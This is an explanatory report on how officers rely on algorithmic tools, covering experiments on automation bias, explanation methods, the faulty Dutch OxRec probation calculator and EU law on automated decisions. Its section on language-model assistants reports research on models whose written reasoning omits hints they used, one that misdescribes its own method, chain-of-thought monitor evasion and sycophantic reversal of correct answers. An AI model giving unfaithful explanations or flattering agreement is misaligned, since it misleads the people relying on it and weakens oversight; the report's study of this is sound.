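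For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this conjoint experiment, he described imaginary systems, varied several of their features at random, and calculated how much each feature changed the average answer. The officers expressed more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left some control to humans and came under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

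Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The officers did distinguish between kinds of system, but none of them had to act on a recommendation. An officer who approves of oversight in a survey may still accept a wrong target when tired.

### More agreement or better decisions

An explanation can make an officer agree with a tool more often without helping her recognise its mistakes. Researchers can separate these effects if they know the right answers and record participants' own answers before showing them the advice.

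In an invented example, an officer and a tool make yes-or-no judgments and disagree on 40 cases. The tool is right in 25 of them and the officer in 15. The table shows what happens if she sees no explanation, a merely persuasive one, or one that exposes the tool's errors.

| Explanation | Switches to the tool when it is right (of 25) | Switches to the tool when it is wrong (of 15) | Correct final decisions (of 40) |
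|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 19 |
| Persuasive | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| Exposes errors | 20 | 3 | 32 |

The persuasive explanation improves her results slightly, but only because the tool is right more often than she is in these cases. She switches to its answer in 60 per cent of cases, whether it is right or wrong. If she always switched, she would do better still, making 25 correct decisions. Only the explanation that exposes errors leads her to rely on the tool appropriately.

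### How the main kinds of explanation work

A feature-contribution display shows how much each fact added to a score, as the earlier table did for two CAS squares. When a model's inputs interact, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so somebody has to decide how to divide the credit. SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages each fact's contribution.

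Suppose a model gives a person with no convictions and no missed appointments a risk of 10 per cent. Convictions alone or missed appointments alone raise the risk to 20 per cent, and both together raise it to 60. For someone with both, the increase of 50 percentage points has to be divided between them. Whichever is counted first adds 10 points, and the other then adds 40. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each 25 points.

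Now the officer learns that the missed appointments were a clerical error. If she subtracts their 25 points from 60, she gets 35 per cent, still above the cut-off of 30. But without them the model would have given this person 20 per cent, which is below the cut-off. The display correctly applied Shapley's rule, but it did not show her what would have changed the result.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly by giving a change that would have led to a different output. The 23-year-old man in the earlier probation example was just above the cut-off of 0.5. With one missed appointment instead of two, his probability would have been about 0.43. With two convictions instead of three, it would have been about 0.40, and at age 25, about 0.33. All three statements are true, so software that shows only one of them also influences what the officer checks. If it shows only the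 change in convictions, she may never look up why he missed the appointments and find that he was in hospital.

As with the predictors in CAS, neither method identifies causes, so the man's actual risk of reoffending might not fall even if he attended every appointment.

An organisation can also have the officer record her own decision before the tool shows its advice. She then has to form a view of the case, and she can see when the advice differs from it. This takes longer, and it may make her more attached to her first answer. For officers who already prefer their own judgment, it could help little or even do harm.

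### What explanations did in experiments

Early experiments had mixed results. Selten and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and a 2021 study in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This corresponds to the persuasive explanation in the table.

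Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no significant difference to these results. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI system, and worse than the AI system alone when it was better than the humans. People who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

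The average covers very different explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants solve mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made it much easier to check the system's answer than to solve the maze alone. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see if it crosses a wall. An officer told "high risk because of three convictions" can confirm the convictions, but that does not tell her whether the risk is high.

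*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reports tests of three ways to make people think, which were asking them to decide before seeing the advice, delaying the advice, and showing it only on request. Together these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. An agency that chose its software by staff preference could therefore end up with the version that encouraged the least thinking.

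Explanations can also build trust for reasons unrelated to their content. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations in any form increased trust, and behaviour based on trust, among citizens who used digital police services. The researchers suggest that citizens may value the effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content. That may be welcome in a public service, but an officer who reacted this way would be easier to mislead. The Dutch police officers gave no clear sign of doing so, perhaps because they had more knowledge of their own to compare with the explanation.

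Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that the value of an explanation in law enforcement depends on the person, the task and the organisation. They want explanations to help officers decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. Most experiments offer only the first two options. In such an experiment, an explanation would look useless if it led officers to recheck the right page of the file but did not change how often they agreed with the algorithm, even though it might be very useful at work.

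### When people trust too little and when they trust too much

Laboratory experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion mostly put people in different situations, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. In the automation experiments that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran in the 1990s, participants monitored a simulated flight with a very reliable but imperfect aid. They missed events that the aid missed, and some followed it even when accurate instruments contradicted it. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts and saw how far off it was. This made them less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

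How visible a tool's errors are can explain much of the difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Better tools can therefore make officers less careful, but this does not make a worse tool preferable, because its extra mistakes may outweigh the added vigilance.

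Experts tend to take less advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. "Aversion" is a fair description here because the answers were known, unlike in the police scenarios. The result also shows why seniority alone does not justify an officer's override.

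A later study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Being able to override a tool may therefore persuade officers to accept it, even though they will rarely correct it.

There is less evidence about time pressure. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave participants logic puzzles and several forms of AI assistance. Pressure changed which form helped most, and people who generally overrelied on the AI responded differently from the others. Haste does not necessarily increase reliance. A hurried police officer may follow the map because she has no time to question it, but she may also be too rushed to open it at all.

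Being answerable for a decision can make officers more or less likely to check an algorithm's advice, depending on what they must answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that participants made fewer automation errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Albright argues that judges in Kentucky followed recommendations partly because these protected them from blame. Having to explain her accuracy gives a participant a reason to check the instruments, but a judge who expects trouble only when she departs from the recommendation has a reason to follow it without checking.

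Kahn and colleagues argue that high automation bias rules out high algorithm aversion. This is true of a person's general attitude to a tool, but an officer who follows the tool selectively can still accept wrong advice on one file and reject correct advice on another.

### When an officer can ask the tool why

Unlike the Dutch intelligence officers, who could not get an answer about a red square, an officer using a language-model assistant can question it. She can ask why it called an asylum claim inconsistent, object to the answer and ask again, and she will get a fluent reply each time. It is harder to establish what the assistant deserves to be trusted with. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, contrasts language models that analyse intelligence or help to plan operations with software that identifies enemy vehicles. In principle, operators can find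 out whether a vehicle was an enemy's and retrain the software if it was wrong. An analysis or a plan often has no single correct version to compare it with.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues report an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. These results support the complaint of Home Office caseworkers that the asylum summaries lacked references to the transcript. Caseworkers could use references to check a summary, whereas more explanation would mainly make them more likely to believe it.

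In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra words did not make the answer more accurate.

The stated reason may also have little to do with what produced the answer. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, one piece of text at a time, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the calculations behind the earlier answer. A reason is faithful if it describes what led to the output. It can be plausible, and even true of the case, without being faithful.

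In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering mentions what influenced the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

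*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the internal workings of a model as it added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method it described was valid, but the model hadn't used that method.

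Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that when a problem is hard enough to require written intermediate steps, those steps have to contain much of the reasoning behind the answer. A model can easily use a hint about a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down. Much of what could go wrong with an official's file, such as the model reacting to a name or a nationality, is probably closer to using a hint than to solving a hard problem. These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems.

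Suppose an AI assistant suggests doubting an asylum claim because two dates conflict. The caseworker can check the dates in the transcript. Even if they do conflict, the applicant's nationality may have prompted the suggestion. Asking the assistant whether it did would only produce another explanation that may not reflect how the suggestion was reached. A better test is to change only the nationality in a copy of the file and run both versions many times, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. If doubts appear in 16 of 20 runs for one nationality and 5 of 20 for the other, nationality affects the suggestion, however the assistant explains it. A caseworker with a full list of claims could hardly test every file this way, but her department could test a sample.

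Arguing with an assistant is also an unreliable way to test its answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found that assistants of the time often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. An officer who objects and receives an apology may think she has found a mistake when the assistant has only changed its answer to match her opinion.

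### What participants in a survey cannot do

The Dutch police officers could not radio a colleague or look up where earlier robbers had fled. They could compare the recommendation only with the short scenario and their own experience. Allegheny County's call screeners had the family's correct history on file and may have used it to compensate for a faulty score. When an experiment leaves out such records, researchers cannot tell an officer who would have looked for evidence from one who simply prefers her own opinion. The experiment can therefore exaggerate selective adherence. It can also understate automation bias, because participants do not have many other cases waiting.

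Short experiments also give participants little time to become complacent. If a tool is right 95 per cent of the time, about 86 per cent of people who complete three cases will see no mistakes (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Researchers therefore often include more errors than a good tool would make, but this may make participants more wary. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of very reliable systems, and call for research on repeated use.

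Participants also have little to lose. The West Point cadets received a few bonus points for completing the survey, however well they identified the targets. But the police experiment kept inattentive participants, because the researchers reasoned that officers at work do not always concentrate either.

An agency could avoid several of these problems by running an experiment during its ordinary work. It could show half its caseworkers a score with the reasons for it and the other half only the score, then log which records they opened, how long they spent on them and what they decided. *Better Together?* randomised access to a child-protection tool in a similar way. If the reasons led caseworkers to open the relevant records more often, and to depart from the tool mainly when it was wrong, that would be much better evidence that the reasons helped than a higher trust rating on a 7-point scale.

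## What inspections found where officers went on trusting a faulty tool

Dutch probation staff used a faulty risk calculator for about seven years before an inspection uncovered the faults. The calculator, OxRec, estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will commit another offence. Staff were using it more than 43,500 times a year, but it had never given the results its designers intended. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which supervises the Dutch probation services, published its findings on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). Its inspectors read the source code, the design documents and the software's change history, and found that the faults dated from OxRec's introduction in 2018.

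### What OxRec calculates

The three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges on a person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending, and conditions that might reduce that risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. Their advice can influence whether a suspect stays in detention before trial, according to *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal memo from the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid).

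A probation officer first collects information about nine areas of the person's life, including housing, money and addiction. She then enters 13 characteristics into OxRec, such as age, sex, income, earlier violence and drug misuse. OxRec gives the probability of any new offence (general reoffending) and of a violent one, within one year and within two. It also gives a category. For general reoffending, "medium" starts at 30 per cent and "high" at 50. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10 and 30 per cent.

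OxRec is a Cox regression, a statistical model of whether and when something happens. Each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a total, x. In the model for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A Cox model turns the total into a probability with a formula of this general form:

p = 1 − S^(e^x)

Here S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within the period. Adding 0.4117 to x multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by e^0.4117, or about 1.5. Lawyers debate whether such a model counts as AI under EU law, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* uses OxRec as its example. But OxRec is simple by current standards, and its weights and formulas are public.

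Researchers at Oxford University built the model from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Before the Dutch probation services adopted it, the developers tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands and found that it considerably overestimated their risk of reoffending. They scaled all the predictions down but kept the Swedish weights. The model was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not. When comparing a randomly chosen person from each group, it gave the reoffender the higher score 75 per cent of the time in Sweden and 68 per cent in the Netherlands. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Different definitions may have contributed. In the Swedish data, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for one's children.

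### Three faults in the software

The worst fault was that the software had swapped two formulas, one for people in detention and one for everyone else, so its estimates were too low for detained people and too high for the others.

The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. This had no further effect, because the formulas for the two groups were swapped and these people therefore still got the right one.

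The weight for drug problems in the model of general reoffending was also 0.512 instead of 0.571. This lowered the estimated rate of reoffending for people with drug problems by about 6 per cent. Someone whose probability should have been 51 per cent would get roughly 49 per cent, and be rated "medium" instead of "high".

Apart from these programming errors, the Dutch version left out two of the original characteristics, migration background and severe mental illness. The probation services left out migration background to avoid discrimination. The software instead gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for that characteristic, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners with a migration background. The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the software scored everyone as having none and underestimated the risk for people with psychosis. The Inspectorate says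 that removing a characteristic properly means recalculating all the weights, since each depends on the others.

### How many ratings were wrong

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors listed every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million of them. For each, they calculated the result the original model should have given and the result the probation software did give. The probabilities always differed, though sometimes by very little. The categories differed less often:

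| Category given by the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are the sources of the 21 per cent for general reoffending and the 6 per cent for violent reoffending that the government later gave to parliament. The second figure is lower because the two swapped formulas differ less for violent offences. In its English press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) instead said that staff had received a wrong assessment in "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. That figure is not in the full report, so it is probably a generous rounding of 21 per cent.

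The press release also presented a share of input combinations as a share of recommendations, which is a bigger problem than the rounding. The simulation counts every combination once, however rare it is. Suppose the category is wrong for 24 per cent of the combinations with at least six months' detention and for 12 per cent of the rest. If three-quarters of the combinations involve such detention, the overall figure is 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 12 = 21 per cent. But if only a fifth of real cases involve it, the share of wrong categories in practice is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 12 = 14.4 per cent. With other error rates, the share in practice could be higher than 21 per cent.

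The weighting also affects the claim that most errors were underestimates. OxRec has four categories for time in detention, and three of them are for six months or longer. If the simulation used all four equally often, three-quarters of its combinations described people whose risk the swap understated. This may largely explain why the probability of general reoffending was too low in 75 per cent of the combinations. Probation staff also use OxRec for suspects and for convicted people who were never detained, so overestimates may have been more common in practice than in the simulation. The inspectors would have needed the real mix of cases to check this.

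### What staff were told about the tool and themselves

Staff had to complete OxRec for every person they advised on, and the software put the percentages and categories into their report. They could depart from the result if they gave reasons.

The training did little to encourage staff to question OxRec. An internal podcast told them not to push the tool aside, because their own judgment was "just as reliable as tossing a coin". It also told them to use both the tool and their judgment, which is hard to reconcile with the first point, since people who judge no better than a coin toss have no basis for disagreeing with the tool. The 68 per cent result in the Dutch test was for the published model, not the software staff used.

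The podcast also said that when OxRec rated the risk as low but staff thought it was medium, they could check whether the percentage was only one or two points away from medium and adjust their judgment accordingly. But for general reoffending, the average error was about 5 points when OxRec underestimated the risk and 6 when it overestimated it, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

Staff received too little training in how OxRec worked to recognise when its results were less reliable. Their screens did not show which characteristics had raised a score, even though the weights were public. The software asked for their final judgment immediately after showing the result. The Inspectorate saw a risk of automation bias and of anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays close to the first number they see.

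The inspectors interviewed five staff who used the tool. Staff said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that they had to think and explain less because of it, and that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. But some also said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. In 2023 and 2024, final judgments matched OxRec in 78 per cent of cases. At 43,500 uses a year, staff departed from it about 9,600 times annually, so they did not follow it blindly.

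The inspectors could establish what the software calculated, what the training said and which safeguards were missing, but they had much less evidence of how officers reasoned about individual cases. They could not tell from a match rate how many officers would have reached the same judgment without OxRec, and the software did not record what officers thought before seeing the score. A 2021 study by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the Inspectorate cites, found that the OxRec score and criminal history had the most influence on final judgments. The researchers did not consider the score decisive, but it was the most influential factor for violent reoffending. Arjen Schmidt of the Inspectorate nevertheless thought staff trusted OxRec too much, according to Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, which reproduces a report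 by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. Officers had to use OxRec, so some of their apparent trust may have been compliance.

### Why the faults were hard to see

The call screeners in Allegheny County could notice a wrong score because a family with five earlier reports still had them on file. Social workers in Bristol noticed that girls they knew were missing from the list. Dutch probation officers had no such clue, because all the facts they entered were correct and only the calculation was wrong. A drug problem still raised the score, as they would expect, but by too little. They also often never learned whether the person reoffended.

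An explanation on the screen might not have helped much. A list of contributions would have shown 0.512 for drug problems, which an officer could have compared with the published number if she had thought to. But the tool applies the swapped formulas after adding up the contributions, so the list could have accurately shown how the total was reached while the final probability was still wrong.

Staff who assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences use three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. They can see how many points each answer adds, and they receive about six months of training. The inspectors found no faults in that software, though nobody had tested two of the three tools on Dutch offenders. Staff's final judgments matched the tools' results in 82.1 per cent of cases, slightly more often than they matched OxRec's. Staff may have had better reasons to agree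 with tools they understood, but the match rate is not enough to confirm that.

The threshold for a "high" rating also differs between these tools. It is a 19.6 per cent chance of reoffending on STATIC-99R and a 50 per cent chance of general reoffending on OxRec. Staff do not see the STATIC-99R percentage, so they could easily take the two ratings to mean the same thing.

### Recalculating a few cases by hand

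Someone could have found the programming errors by inventing a few people, calculating each one's risk in a spreadsheet with the published formulas, and comparing the results with the probation software's scores for the same people.

The table shows what such a check might have found for general reoffending. It uses the real weights for drug problems but invented values of S (0.65 for people in detention and 0.72 for everyone else). It leaves out all other characteristics.

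| Invented person | Published formula | Probation software |
|---|---|---|
| Detained for a year, no drug problem | 35% (medium) | 28% (low) |
| Never detained, no drug problem | 28% (low) | 35% (medium) |
| Detained for a year, drug problem | 53% (high) | 42% (medium) |
| Never detained, drug problem | 44% (medium) | 51% (high) |
| Detained for four months, no drug problem | 35% (medium) | 35% (medium) |

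The first two rows are mirror images, which points to the swap. Even after correcting for it, the results for the two people with drug problems are about 2 points too low, so the drug weight must be wrong too. The last row looks right because two errors cancel out. Fixing only the swap would lower this person's result from 35 to 28 per cent. The check therefore has to be repeated after every change, as the Inspectorate recommends.

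Recalculation shows whether software follows a formula, but not whether the formula predicts well. The probation services would have needed to compare predictions with later convictions to find that out, and they had no plans to do so regularly. Recalculation also requires a record of the formula, so it was impossible in Bristol, where nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

Sorting the cases where staff departed from OxRec's rating might also have revealed the swap. If officers had often raised the rating for people in detention and lowered it for others, someone looking at all 9,600 departures a year could have asked why. An individual officer saw only her own cases and would have had little reason to suspect a pattern.

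The Inspectorate found that the probation services had made no single person or body responsible for using and maintaining the algorithms. Expertise was spread across the three organisations, people gave advice as questions came up, and the three sets of directors made the decisions. The software tests were too weak to find the errors. Schmidt likewise blamed a lack of checks and expertise.

Publishing the formulas in a scientific journal made it possible for anyone to check the software's calculations, but did not make this anyone's task. An officer could in theory have done it, but it was hardly part of her job. The Oxford researchers knew the formulas, but the errors were in the probation services' own software. Those who built or accepted that software were the obvious people to check it, and the directors who made OxRec compulsory should have made sure that they did.

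Even public criticism did not lead to a check. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The probation services replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister told parliament that the score reflected socioeconomic status. The Inspectorate considers both neighbourhood and income likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and found that the probation services had taken no steps in the following five years to measure or prevent discrimination. The services had also said that the score changed the probability by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average, which makes it harder to justify keeping it. The dispute was about what should go into the formula, and nobody seems to have asked whether the software applied it correctly.

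### Seven months to pause a "mirror"

The Inspectorate told the heads of the probation services about its first findings in July 2025. They paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 times in between. In the government's response to the report, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary for justice said the probation services had corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025. He mentioned "some adjustments" but did not say that the other faults had been repaired. If the six-month rule was still in place, people with short detentions would have started to get the wrong formula.

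His successor, Van Bruggen, defended the delay in written answers to the MP Struijs, published as *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026). She said that what looked like a small change affected many people's daily work, and that new working arrangements took time.

Yet the ministry also described OxRec as a "mirror" that staff used to check their own judgment, and said it never decided anything. If its role was that minor, removing it should not take seven months.

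While OxRec is paused, staff assess risk with the structured questionnaire, and a colleague may review the result. The ministry wants to bring OxRec back once the probation services have made all the improvements, and promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether staff have started using OxRec again.

The Inspectorate did not investigate how much the wrong scores had changed the advice, or what prosecutors and judges did with that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, all citing the rating for general reoffending, where errors were most common. The MP Coenradie asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsh punishment because of an algorithm. Van Bruggen answered no in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), but this is weak reassurance because nobody had checked for such cases.

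The ministry says nobody can check how the errors affected officers' advice, because the advice always rested on a human judgment that cannot be reconstructed. That is true of individual cases, but researchers could estimate the average effect if the probation services still have the old inputs and final judgments. They could compare people whose displayed scores fell just below and just above 50 per cent, as Stevenson and Doleac did with the cut-off in Virginia. If officers judged the second group to be much riskier, the label itself had influenced them. The researchers could then recalculate the old scores and estimate how many judgments the wrong labels had changed, though not which ones.

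### Hits and flags that nobody can evaluate

The police officers who use iTrechter, another Dutch algorithm, have more freedom to ignore it. It searches data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for behaviour that fits a criminal profile, and reports a "hit" when it finds a match. *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examines how a team that works on motorways and other main routes uses it. The team's officers use their own experience to choose which hits to follow, and they need more than a single hit before they can use their police powers.

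The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each profile, no profile may run for more than a year, and the team often discusses the profiles with the people who build them. But the police had not carried out the legally required data protection assessment, and their procedure did not cover indirect discrimination. They had also been trying for five years to replace the outdated software.

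The police call applications like iTrechter very valuable, but they do not keep track of what this team's hits lead to, so nobody knows how many hits officers followed or how many of those produced a result. The team adjusts its profiles from experience, which, without records, is limited to the stops officers chose to make and happen to remember. If they mostly follow hits that fit their expectations, the profiles may come to fit those expectations too. A log of hits, decisions and results would help, but it would not show what officers missed by ignoring a hit. To find that out, officers would have to investigate a random sample of the hits they would normally ignore.

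In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to flag applications that might contain errors, and an official then reviewed them by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who knew this could have objected to it, but one who saw only the flag had to search the file for whatever might be wrong.

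Such a search can make a poor model look good. If 30 per cent of all applications contain some small mistake, officials who review only flagged applications will find mistakes in about 30 per cent of them even when the model flags at random. They would also have to review some unflagged applications to discover that the flags were no better than chance.

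## What the law requires of officers who decide with an algorithm

European law treats an officer's part in a decision as a safeguard. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not apply if an officer takes the decision herself, so it matters in law whether she really decides or only passes on a score.

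A separate EU directive, not the GDPR, covers the police when they process data to prevent or investigate crime. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions in terms similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's highest court has interpreted Article 22 in two cases, but both were about credit scores and apply to police work only by analogy.

### When a score counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

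In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

The judges also wanted to ensure that someone had to explain the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally lacks the information. The Court therefore placed the duty to explain on whoever calculates the score. An officer who cannot trace how a score was calculated is in the same position as the bank.

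An officer's signature may not be enough to take a public authority's decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If officers almost always follow the score, the authority may need a law that permits automated decisions and gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. Such a finding is difficult to make from case records. Suppose an authority rejects 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have rejected 93 of those 95 without seeing a score, they have hardly drawn on it. If they would have rejected only 50, the score changed the outcome for 45 applicants. The records would look the same in both situations.

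Dutch probation officers' judgments matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases, which is well short of "almost all". The officers also only advise the judge or prosecutor who decides. A court applying the SCHUFA ruling to OxRec would have to find out how strongly the officers drew on the score and how strongly the judges drew on the officers' advice.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed.

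### What counts as human involvement

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data, and routinely signing off a score does not count as involvement.

An officer can meet these conditions without tracing the calculation. Even if she cannot find out why a man scored high, she can read his file, weigh what the tool left out and reach her own view. An officer who has the whole formula but no time to read the file is more likely to fail to meet them.

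It is harder to say how much an officer must know about a tool to be competent to overrule it. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security treated probation officers' poor training in OxRec as a risk to meaningful human involvement, even though the officers were free to depart from its result.

### What explanation the affected person is owed

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. A Vienna court appointed an expert to say what else the company had to tell her. He listed her data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she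 could check what it told her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. The company must still give an explanation when the calculation is complex.

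The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation would probably help the 23-year-old man in the invented probation example more than the formula would. However, he could not use it to check whether the software had applied the formula correctly.

The words "actually applied" matter because the probation services' software did not perform the calculation in OxRec's published formula. If the services had explained a rating by citing that formula, they would have described the wrong calculation. An authority that stores only the newest score would have a similar problem explaining a decision from last year.

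Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. A public authority that buys a tool would therefore be unwise to accept a contract that prevents the supplier from explaining how the tool works.

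The right to an explanation of the score belongs to the person affected, so an officer cannot use it to demand one. It covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. If an officer reads the file and makes a real decision of her own, the person loses this right. National law often requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but an officer can do that without knowing the reasons for the score.

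### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and employers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with decisions in which an officer does take part. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III, among them assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

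- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 mainly sets out what a system must make possible. It doesn't oblige an officer to override a score that she suspects is wrong, and an officer who is aware of automation bias can still be affected by it. But a supplier would struggle to argue that officers can interpret a score correctly if their screens don't show what raised it, as with OxRec.

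Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think a system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the supervisor. The Dutch probation services took seven months to pause OxRec after the Inspectorate's warning, a delay that would be hard to defend under this rule.

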